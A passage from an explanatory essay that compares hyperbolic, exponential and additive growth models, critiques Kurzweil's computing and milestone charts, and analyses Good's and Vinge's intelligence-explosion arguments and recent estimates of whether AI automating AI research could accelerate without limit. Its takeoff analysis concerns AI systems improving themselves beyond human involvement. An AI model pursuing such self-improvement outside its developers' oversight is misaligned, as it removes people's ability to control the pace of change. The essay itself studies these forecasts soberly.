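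This weakens the case for the hyperbola as a mechanism, because higher productivity does not by itself make productivity grow faster. Growth still accelerated from era to era, since it started at a higher rate after each break than before. But the breaks have not kept coming closer together. They were 180 and then 100 years apart, and if the intervals had kept shrinking in proportion, another break would have been due in about 1986, but Philippon finds none after the 1930s.

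The early dates are less reliable than the recent one. For the years before 1890, Philippon had no figures for hours worked and estimated productivity from British income per person, so the break around 1650 may partly reflect people working longer hours. The evidence also comes from individual countries, mostly rich ones. It does not measure world output, which depends on population and on poorer countries catching up.

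Whether the line is straight also depends on how productivity is defined. Output per hour rises faster than TFP because more productive economies accumulate more capital. If capital receives a third of income, output per hour is proportional to TFP to the power of 1.5, so it curves upwards when TFP is straight. The growth rate of output per hour still falls, with a feedback exponent of −⅔. The falling growth rate therefore depends less on the definition of productivity than the straight line does.

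*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares the additive and exponential models by how well each predicts US productivity ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 are not enough to distinguish the two, partly because the break around 1930 looks like exponential acceleration. With data up to 2022, the probability of the additive model is close to 1, even if its initial probability is low. That figure assumes one of the two models is right. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a weaker upward curve might survive the test.

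### One curve or several

A fair comparison has to charge a model for its extra constants. One common method is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n·ln(mean squared error) + k·ln(n)

where n is the number of observations, k the number of constants, and a lower score is better. Hanson has 54 observations. His sum of four exponentials has eight constants and an average error of 1.8%, while his best hyperbola has three constants and an error of 10%. Treating these averages as root mean squares, the better fit is worth about 185 points and the five extra constants cost 20, so the exponentials win easily.

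But the method assumes that errors are independent. The data swing away from Hanson's model for 500 to 1,500 years at a time, so neighbouring observations share much of their error and the figure of 54 overstates the evidence. A commenter on Garfinkel's post argues for simplicity on Bayesian grounds, because a model with three exponentials must spread its prior probability over many possible values of its constants, which makes any particular version less likely. Another replies that knowledge of similar systems can easily outweigh this difference, but neither consideration gives a number that everyone would accept.

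When the date of a break isn't known beforehand, the usual procedure tries every possible date and keeps the one that improves the fit most. Some date will look good even in random data, so the test needs a higher threshold than it would for a date chosen in advance. For a change in one constant, the usual 5% threshold for the test statistic is about 9 instead of about 4. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method extends the search to several breaks.

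Philippon used their method on US productivity and found one break, in 1933, with a test statistic of 21.7, which passes even the higher threshold. The year is uncertain, and he gives a range from the late 1920s to the Second World War. A break is even harder to recognise at the time. He estimates that a statistician in Britain would not have detected the change of 1830 until about 1850.

The most demanding test is to fit the models to earlier data and compare their forecasts with what happened later. From 1947 to 1983, an exponential and a straight line fit US productivity about equally well. When Philippon extended both to 2019, the straight line stayed close to the data and the exponential ended far too high. Across 23 countries since 1890, the ten-year forecast errors of the additive (straight-line) model averaged 13% of a country's mean productivity, compared with 17% for the exponential.

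Hanson's models show that a close fit can mislead. The CES version has the same number of constants as the sum and an 8.5% smaller squared error, so its BIC is better by about five points. But when Hanson fitted both to data ending in 1900, the sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the CES version predicted 22-fold. It actually grew 37-fold. Hanson still preferred the CES version. The sum's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the form of both models already knowing how output had grown in the twentieth century.

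A forecast test must cover enough time for the competing curves to separate. Jones and colleagues estimate that if an exponential and a straight line both start growing at 2% a year, and the measurement error is 1%, they take about ten years to differ by twice that error. By the same reasoning, if a hyperbola and an exponential both start at 0.1% a year, a typical pre-industrial rate, and population is known to within 10%, they take about 420 years to differ by twice the error. Few pre-industrial periods that long have population records that accurate.

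### The same past, different centuries

The models' projections diverge quickly beyond the period covered by the data. With population held constant, Philippon's additive model puts US output in 2060 at 1.59 times its 2020 level, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76. The exponential model puts it at about twice the 2020 level, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6. The table extends both projections to 2120 and adds the other models.

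| Model | Quantity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Additive productivity, no new break | US output, constant population | 2.6 times the 2020 level in 2120 |
| Exponential productivity, 1.2% a year | US output, constant population | 6 times the 2020 level in 2120 |
| Additive productivity, with a break in 2060 as large as that of the 1930s | US output, constant population | 8 times the 2020 level in 2120 |
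| Hanson's next mode, doubling every two weeks | World output | 67 million-fold growth in a year |
| Roodman's hyperbola | World output | Infinite in about 2047 |
| Yakovenko's peak | World population | 5.8 billion in 2062 |

Philippon proposes a model in which productivity grows by the same amount each year until a break occurs. A break sets a new yearly increment in proportion to the level productivity has already reached. He puts the chance of a break at 0.5% to 1% a year, an estimate based on three breaks in nearly four centuries. At that rate, the probability of at least one break in the next hundred years is between 39% and 63%. A single new break would make more difference to US output in 2120 than the choice between additive and exponential growth.

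## What do Kurzweil's trend charts show?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI by 2029 and a technological singularity in 2045. He supports these dates with two kinds of chart. One shows how much computing a dollar buys, and the other shows how quickly milestones have followed one another, from the first cells to the Internet. The computing chart shows growth speeding up during the twentieth century, but Kurzweil's later figures show no speed-up since 2000. The milestone chart is weaker evidence, because a list of events can produce the same pattern even if history never accelerated.

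### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil proposed that the rate of change in evolutionary systems, including technology, tends to increase exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argued that each stage supplies better tools for building the next, and that a technology attracts more money as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself. When one method reaches its limits, he expects another to replace it. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) dated the singularity to 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both that date and 2029.

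According to Kurzweil's 2001 essay, the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That figure follows if every decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, but continuous doubling gives about 14,800 years. A larger problem is that overall progress has no agreed unit, so the claim depends on what the charts can show.

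The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd. Kurzweil had equated the achievements of the twentieth century with 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and expected the next such advance to take 14 years and the one after that seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But a rate that doubles every decade gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These shrink too slowly to have a finite sum, so under the law as Kurzweil states it, progress never becomes infinite.

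### Computation per dollar

Kurzweil's computing chart plots how many calculations per second 49 well-known calculators and computers each provided for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. They range from the electromechanical machines used in the 1890 US census to computers built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic vertical axis, so growth was faster than exponential. He estimates that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

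He fitted the data with

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11

where C is calculations per second for $1,000 and t is the year. The table gives values from this formula.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2024 | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
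| 2100 | 2.3 × 10⁵⁸ | 4 months |

This curve is a double exponential. Its growth rate doubles about every 57 years but is finite on every date, and 2045 is not a special point on the curve.

Kurzweil derives the curve from a simple model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to the total computing in use, which is power per dollar times spending. It follows that

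growth rate of computing per dollar = k × spending

with k a constant. Constant spending gives exponential growth, and exponentially growing spending gives a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay has the square of time in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. The formula he fitted to the data doesn't have this error.)

The model fits the history of spending badly. If the growth rate rose 3.4-fold in a century, the model requires spending to have risen by the same factor, which is far too little for an industry that barely existed in 1900. The model also treats spending as a function of the date. If cheaper computing attracted more spending, so that spending rose as a power of C, the equation would become the hyperbolic growth equation, which has a singular date. Kurzweil's verbal argument, in which better results attract more resources,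 is closer to this version than to the one he solved.

Other data also show long-term acceleration. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* found that storage, bandwidth, calculations per second and their costs all improved faster than exponentially. Its results were inconclusive on whether curves with a finite-time singularity fitted better than curves without one.

The acceleration was uneven. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that performance improved by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The rate was under 30% in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% after 1980. A slowdown followed by a jump looks more like a change of growth regime than a steadily rising growth rate.

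Since 2000, computing per dollar has fallen behind Kurzweil's formula. In a 2024 talk, he said a new Nvidia chip performed half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The formula gives about 46 times as much for that year. If computing per dollar matched the formula in 2000, it then doubled every 1.4 years on average, while the formula's doubling time fell from 1.2 years to about 0.9. The true doubling time may be longer than 1.4 years, because recent AI chips get much of their speed from simpler, less precise calculations than older computers performed.

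Estimates of the recent pace differ. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that Kurzweil's trend continued through 2023, but acknowledges that other analyses find a doubling time of two to three years. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* tentatively concludes that progress has been slower than usual, but warns that the records use different measures of performance. If computing per dollar has kept doubling every 1.4 to 3 years since 2024, $1,000 buys roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2026, compared with the formula's figure of about 10¹⁷.

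### Why 2045?

The date is when computing would reach a level that Kurzweil chose. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which he took to be the capacity of all human brains together. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would have a billion times that capacity. He considered this change large enough to call a singularity, a word that the mathematician Vernor Vinge had popularised.

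The date depends on the threshold. With the 2001 formula and that essay's slightly higher estimate of brain capacity, the millionfold level arrives in 2042, the billionfold level in 2049 and the trillionfold level in 2055. Kurzweil points out that under this formula, even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate moves his dates by only a few years. This also means that the data do not single out any of these years, whereas a hyperbola's singular date comes from the fit. Kurzweil writes that mathematically "the growth rates remain finite", and that the singularity will look like a rupture only to people with today's abilities.

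### Why milestones fall on a straight line

*Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the reference list for Kurzweil's best-known milestone chart, defines the horizontal axis as how long ago an event happened and the vertical axis as the number of years until the next event. In the version with two logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line, from gaps of billions of years in the distant past to gaps of a few years recently. Kurzweil takes the line as evidence that evolution and technology have followed one accelerating trend.

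Part of the pattern follows from how the chart measures time. The gap after an event can't be longer than the time between that event and today, so every point lies on or below the diagonal where the two are equal. An event lies far below the diagonal only if the list contains another event soon after it. Lists of universal history contain few closely spaced events from the distant past, because people remember and record recent events in more detail and leave out most earlier ones.

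Suppose a village has had one notable event every year for 1,000 years. Its chronicler, writing in 2000, has room for seven and chooses those from 1,000, 300, 100, 30, 10, 3 and 1 years earlier.

| Years before 2000 | Years to the next listed event | Apparent events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.0014 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

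The apparent rate of events rises 350-fold, although the true rate is constant. On logarithmic axes, the gaps between events form an almost perfectly straight line, and the apparent rate follows the hyperbola 1.5/(2000 − t). A chronicler who compiled the list the same way in 1900 would have placed the singularity in that year.

Critics charge that Kurzweil selected events that would produce the line. He replied with a chart of fifteen lists from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked the events himself, but the compilers of those lists were also looking back from the present and gave more detail to recent times.

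Many of the gaps between events in Sagan's list reflect the units of his "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year. On that calendar, a day lasts about 41 million years and a second about 475. The gaps in his list are about 40 million years for most of the period from the first fish to the first flowers, and 400 to 500 years from the first Egyptian dynasties to the Renaissance. Within that second period, his events don't accelerate at all.

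Two other lists end with modern or early humans and then "present" or "us". The gap between the last two entries is almost exactly the time from the human entry to today, so the point automatically falls on the diagonal. The lists also date the control of fire anywhere from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago, a disagreement that is hard to see on an axis that covers ten billion years.

Some of the acceleration is surely real. Genetic evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce new types of animal, while people have changed their tools within centuries or decades. But a straight line on this chart cannot measure how much faster change has become, because an uneven selection of events would produce a similar line.

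### Two lists and their singular dates

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, combined many of these sources into 27 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil also plotted. The physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, took the rate of events as 1 divided by the gap to the next one and obtained

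Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

For Panov's list, the corresponding fit that Bellina and colleagues quote is

Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

The constants mean that on Modis's list, about half of the time remaining before 2029 passes between each milestone and the next. On Panov's list, slightly more than half of the time remaining before 2027 passes between milestones.

For Modis's list, the hyperbola has an R² of 0.999, compared with 0.28 for an exponential. Korotayev concludes that Kurzweil misdescribed his own chart by calling the pattern exponential and overlooking a curve with a true singular date. Korotayev is right about the shape of the curve, but the high R² doesn't show that history followed it. The village chronicle fits its hyperbola slightly better. Because the gaps on Modis's list span eight powers of ten, R² would still be about 0.98 even if every gap were wrong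 by a factor of two.

The long record also does little to narrow down the date of the singularity. Moving it from 2029 to 2129 would change the time between the invention of agriculture and the singularity by less than 1%. The date therefore depends on the last few gaps between events, where the choice of events matters most.

Korotayev's best argument is that Modis and Panov compiled their lists of milestones independently. They didn't know of each other's work, used no source in common, and gave only one milestone the same name and date. This makes it unlikely that one person's choice of milestones produced the curve. But two people who look back from about 2000 and thin out older events in the same way will both find a singularity not long after 2000, whatever sources they use.

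Taken literally, the curves imply four new milestones on Modis's scale between 1995 and November 2026, in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. On Panov's curve, which becomes infinite in 2027, a transition comparable to the rise of farming should now come every few weeks. Korotayev does not expect this, and interprets the singular date as an inflection point after which global development will begin to slow.

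### New things from combinations of old ones

Bellina and colleagues offer a mechanism for the hyperbola. They suppose that new things arise by combining existing ones, and that larger combinations are less likely to succeed. If there are M milestones so far, and each extra element in a combination multiplies its chance of success by α, adding up all possible combinations gives approximately

rate of new milestones = ν·(1 + α)^M

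where ν sets the timescale. Each milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + α. The rate itself then obeys the hyperbolic growth equation with B equal to 1:

rate = 1/[ln(1 + α)·(T − t)]

Each milestone raises the rate by an estimated 67% on Modis's list (α = 0.67) and 84% on Panov's (α = 0.84). The number of milestones grows as the logarithm of 1/(T − t), much more slowly than their rate.

This differs from their account of population, in which only pairs combine and the number of people itself follows a hyperbola. Korotayev treats the similarity between the milestone and population equations as a sign of a common regularity. Bellina and colleagues call it a mistake to assume that the same process produced both.

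The fit cannot confirm the mechanism, because any rule that multiplies the rate by a fixed factor at each milestone gives the same curve, and so does the chronicler's habit. Some milestones also match the theory poorly. For example, Modis's list includes the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which was not a combination of earlier milestones.

Bellina and colleagues' fits put the singularity in 2058 ± 18 years for Modis's list and 2016 ± 3 years for Panov's. Much of the gap between 2058 and Korotayev's 2029 comes from how Modis's list is dated. Modis counted years back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues count the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome in 2015. Counting from 2000 moves their date to 2038, and 2029 is then well within the margin of error. The predicted date shifts by 20 years when "the present" does, as one would expect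 if the curve partly reflects the compiler's viewpoint.

US patents are a useful comparison because the patent office recorded them as it granted them, so the early ones are not undercounted in hindsight. The number of patents rose rapidly until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since then, with no singular date. Bellina and colleagues explain this with the same model of combinations, using as elements the technology codes that the office assigns to classify inventions. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes, but the number of codes grew linearly until 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since laws and business habits affect how many people apply for. Still, they show that combining old things to make new ones need not produce hyperbolic growth.

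### The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

The 2029 forecast is not yet due. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". His 2001 essay defines human-level intelligence to include artistic ability, responding to emotion and physically moving through the world. In late 2026, AI systems can write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, but no machine can do all the physical work that people do. The forecast looks much more plausible than it did in 1999, though it could still fail under this demanding definition.

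Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI in 2029 could still prove right, but he was wrong about much of how it would be reached. He put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010, which they did in about 2012. He expected $1,000 to buy the same capacity in about 2023, but by his own figures it bought only a fortieth of that in 2024. He thought the most promising way to develop the software was to copy the brain's design, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning brains from inside by 2030. AI has instead advanced mainly by training artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. He did mention this approach, and he also expected computers to learn by reading the world's literature.

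Kurzweil defines the 2045 singularity as people multiplying their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. The hardware is far behind the schedule from which he derived the date. Getting from 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 to 10²⁶ takes about 37.5 doublings. Counting from 2024, that level would arrive in about 2077 if each doubling took 1.4 years, and between 2099 and 2137 if each took two to three years. To reach it by 2045, computing per dollar would have to double about every seven months. Spending ten times as much as he assumed would bring the date forward by only about five years at 1.4 years per doubling. Better algorithms could achieve more with each calculation, but his derivation doesn't include such gains. The amount of computing also doesn't show whether people will be able to merge with AI.

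## What growth law follows from Good's and Vinge's arguments?

Neither argument implies a particular growth law. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, and Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would make the future unpredictable. The growth of a self-improving machine's capability may be hyperbolic, exponential or slowing, depending on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Estimates of that rate for AI research fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

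### Good's machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, Good implicitly repeats this step, with each machine designing its successor. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

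The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because they don't specify how much better each machine is or how long it takes to design. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, which designs one 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, for ever, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. If each successor is twice as good as the last and takes a year to design, growth is exponential, and there is no singularity because the design time is fixed.

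### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA symposium. He described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks and their users might "wake up" together, close links with computers might make people superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human brain.

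Vinge expected this within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, and about four years remain until 2030.

Vinge fitted no curve and wrote no equation, and the only measured trend behind these dates was the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes largely depend. That improvement is exponential, so it does not become infinite at any finite date. Using it to predict when machines will reach human level also requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Vinge mentioned a minority view that the computers of the time might be up to ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. At one doubling every 18 months, closing that gap would take 50 years. In that case, he thought, there might never be a singularity, because hardware progress would level off when people could no longer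 automate the increasingly complex design work.

Vinge comes closest to a growth law when he suggests that superhuman minds would create even more intelligent ones on an even shorter timescale. This does not imply a singularity, because shrinking intervals can still add up to an infinite time.

Vinge's claim that prediction fails doesn't depend on the growth law. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth, and argued that people couldn't foresee what superhuman minds would do, just as animals can't foresee what people do. If he is right, prediction would fail even if intelligence rose slowly past the human level.

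### Testing the exponent

The simplest equation for the argument lets the speed of improvement depend on a power of intelligence, I:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here c sets the speed of growth, and p is 1 plus the feedback exponent B. The machine improves itself whenever c is positive. In every column of the table, intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at 20% a year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
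|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 20 | 9 | 54.6 | no value |

With p = 0.5, the growth rate falls to 10% a year by year 10. Intelligence still rises by larger amounts each year, but the first doubling takes 4.1 years and the second takes 5.9. With p = 1, every doubling takes 3.5 years. With p = 1.5, the growth rate doubles whenever intelligence quadruples, and the curve becomes infinite after 10 years.

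The value of p depends on how one measures intelligence. If a score grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so p is 1 for the score and 0 for its logarithm. Changing the scale can therefore turn accelerating growth into steady growth, which is a problem for any estimate of p based on test scores. It cannot remove a singularity, however, provided the new measure also rises without limit.

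### Solomonoff's model and a successor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early worked version of this argument in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). According to Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), the model tracks the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI. That size depends on how much money goes into AI and how much computing a dollar buys. AI labour speeds up the improvement of computers, which in turn increases the computing a dollar buys.

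Two equations express these assumptions:

dC/dt = R·x

(1/x)·dx/dt = a·C

C is the size of the community, R the yearly spending on AI, x the number of researcher-equivalents that a dollar buys, and a a constant. If spending is steady, combining the equations gives

dC/dt = ½·a·C² + a constant

Once the community is large, this is the self-improvement equation with p = 2, so C becomes infinite in finite time. Suppose computing per dollar initially doubles every four years. If AI spending initially adds the equivalent of 1% of the community a year, the singularity is 21 years away. At 10% it is 11 years away, and at 100% it is four and a half years away.

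The singularity depends on the feedback from researchers to computers. If computing per dollar grew exponentially regardless of who worked on it, the community would also grow only exponentially. The model also assumes that a researcher improves computers by the same percentage however advanced the computers already are. If ideas get harder to find, that percentage falls as computers improve. Jones's research equation represents this with an exponent φ on existing technology, and the model then has a singularity only when φ is above zero.

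Kendiukhov's own model has two stages. While people design AI, its level A grows exponentially:

dA/dt = k·I·A

where I is now the fixed intelligence of the human engineers. When A reaches I, the AI takes over as the engineer and replaces I in the equation, which becomes dA/dt = k·A², a hyperbola.

In his example, processor performance stands for intelligence and doubles every 18 months, and the brain is 100 times as fast as the best computer of about 2020. Computers take ten years to catch up. They are then still improving at a continuous rate of about 46% a year, so hyperbolic growth from that point reaches the singularity in another 2.2 years, or about 12 years in total.

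The date is much less certain than this suggests, because the estimates of the brain's computing power that Kendiukhov quotes range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ calculations per second. The highest estimate puts the singularity 42 years away, and the lowest puts it in about 2005. In the model, past progress also comes from a fixed level of human intelligence, and the growing number of researchers needed to keep chips improving is left out.

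### When AI supplies the research effort

Modern versions start from the same research equation that economists use for human inventors, with an extra constant:

dA/dt = c·E^λ·A^φ

A is now the efficiency of AI software and E is research effort. The constant λ measures the returns to parallel effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers working at once make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as much because they partly duplicate one another's work. As before, φ describes how past progress helps or hinders new progress.

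Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(λ+φ)

This is the self-improvement equation with p = λ + φ. Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1, which, for φ below 1, is the same as

r = λ/(1−φ) > 1

The ratio r is called the returns to research effort. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of effort, so each doubling of effort has brought r doublings of efficiency. When AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles effort, so the growth rate of efficiency rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

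As in Kremer's model, ideas can get harder to find while progress accelerates. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise notes, without the equation, that shared methods and a larger workforce can outweigh the extra work each improvement takes. For example, over the roughly four decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which makes r roughly 5. For the whole US economy, their figures make r only about one third.

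The equation describes a growing number of AI researchers, while Good's argument was about machines becoming more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

### Estimates of r for AI software

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, relies on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. According to the paper, Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI and measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to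 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1, at which the loop weakens.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and 1−φ = 1.01. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. Taken literally, the equation gives infinite efficiency two months later. Chan and colleagues reject that result because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually.

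A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. Growth models usually assume λ is at most 1, since researchers get in one another's way. Past growth rates give a more reliable estimate of r than of λ and φ separately. If r is still 1.39 but λ is 1, the growth rate rises more slowly with each doubling, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

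The data may also make r look too high. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. The estimates also measure how much compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, while the number of AI researchers depends more directly on how much compute each one takes to run. Nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running.

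Even a favourable r doesn't show how quickly each round of improvement can happen. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but by the third doubling the 17-month schedule allows only 2.6 months. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement that can produce.

The 17-month figure applies only after AI has taken over all AI research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI becomes as good as human experts at this work without costing more to run, a single company's computers could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They divide the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount AI systems produce on a day-long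 research task. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, so research effort would increase enormously, but this would not affect whether r is above 1.

### If experiments need more hardware

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and better software cannot by itself build more computers. Suppose research effort combines the two:

E = (AI labour)^s × (experiments)^(1−s)

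where s is the share of the work that labour does. If the amount of experimentation is fixed, only the first factor grows with software efficiency, and the condition for acceleration becomes

s·r > 1

At r = 1.39, s must be above 0.72 for progress to speed up. Researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a leading model, by one estimate. If that share reflects how much labour contributes, s·r is 0.46 and progress slows down. If labour cannot replace experiments at all, effort stops growing. With φ near zero, as in the averaged estimates above, efficiency then rises by the same amount each year.

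Better software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If small experiments are informative, doubling efficiency doubles the number of both experiments and researchers, and the condition is again r > 1. But if researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the most advanced models, the experiments grow along with the models, and efficiency gains don't allow more of them. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible in that case. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, so it is unclear which case is closer to reality.

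Some algorithms also work well only on large computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T)·T

where T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until developers get more computers. Past progress does seem to have favoured large scales. One estimate that they cite finds that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. This may partly be because researchers had little reason to look for methods that suited scarce computing while computing was growing so fast.

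### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could now keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Their condition is

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of log efficiency) > 1

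They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs, including computing, have both roughly tripled each year. A regression of the index on computing power gives 6.5 for the last factor, assuming that better software raises capability as much as an equal increase in training compute. The condition therefore requires research effort to rise by about 15% for each point on the index.

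Doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points, and at 15% per point, those 4.5 points must double research effort. In the equation for fully automated research, this doubling happens automatically.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, so doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

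The 9% figure is probably too high. It comes from engineers' own impressions, and labour is only part of research effort. It also combines one model's index score with a survey that Anthropic published for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If research inputs triple each year, it depends on how fast software efficiency improves:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Required gain in effort per index point |
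|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth across this range, although the lower ones cover only initial training. At the highest estimate, a 9% gain would be enough. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless growth in software efficiency has also sped up, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

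In a 2026 research note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also believe the threshold has not been reached but is probably getting closer. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration may not last. Suppose two steps in training each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating the cost of that step would double overall efficiency, but AI could then improve it no further. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to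 a robot that helps to pick apples, and so far AI has mostly found the easy improvements, which correspond to the low-hanging apples.

The acceleration could also be limited to certain skills. The loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, and many of these are easy to test automatically. Software and mathematics could therefore advance much faster than work where feedback is slow or success is hard to judge.

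## Is measured AI progress faster than exponential?

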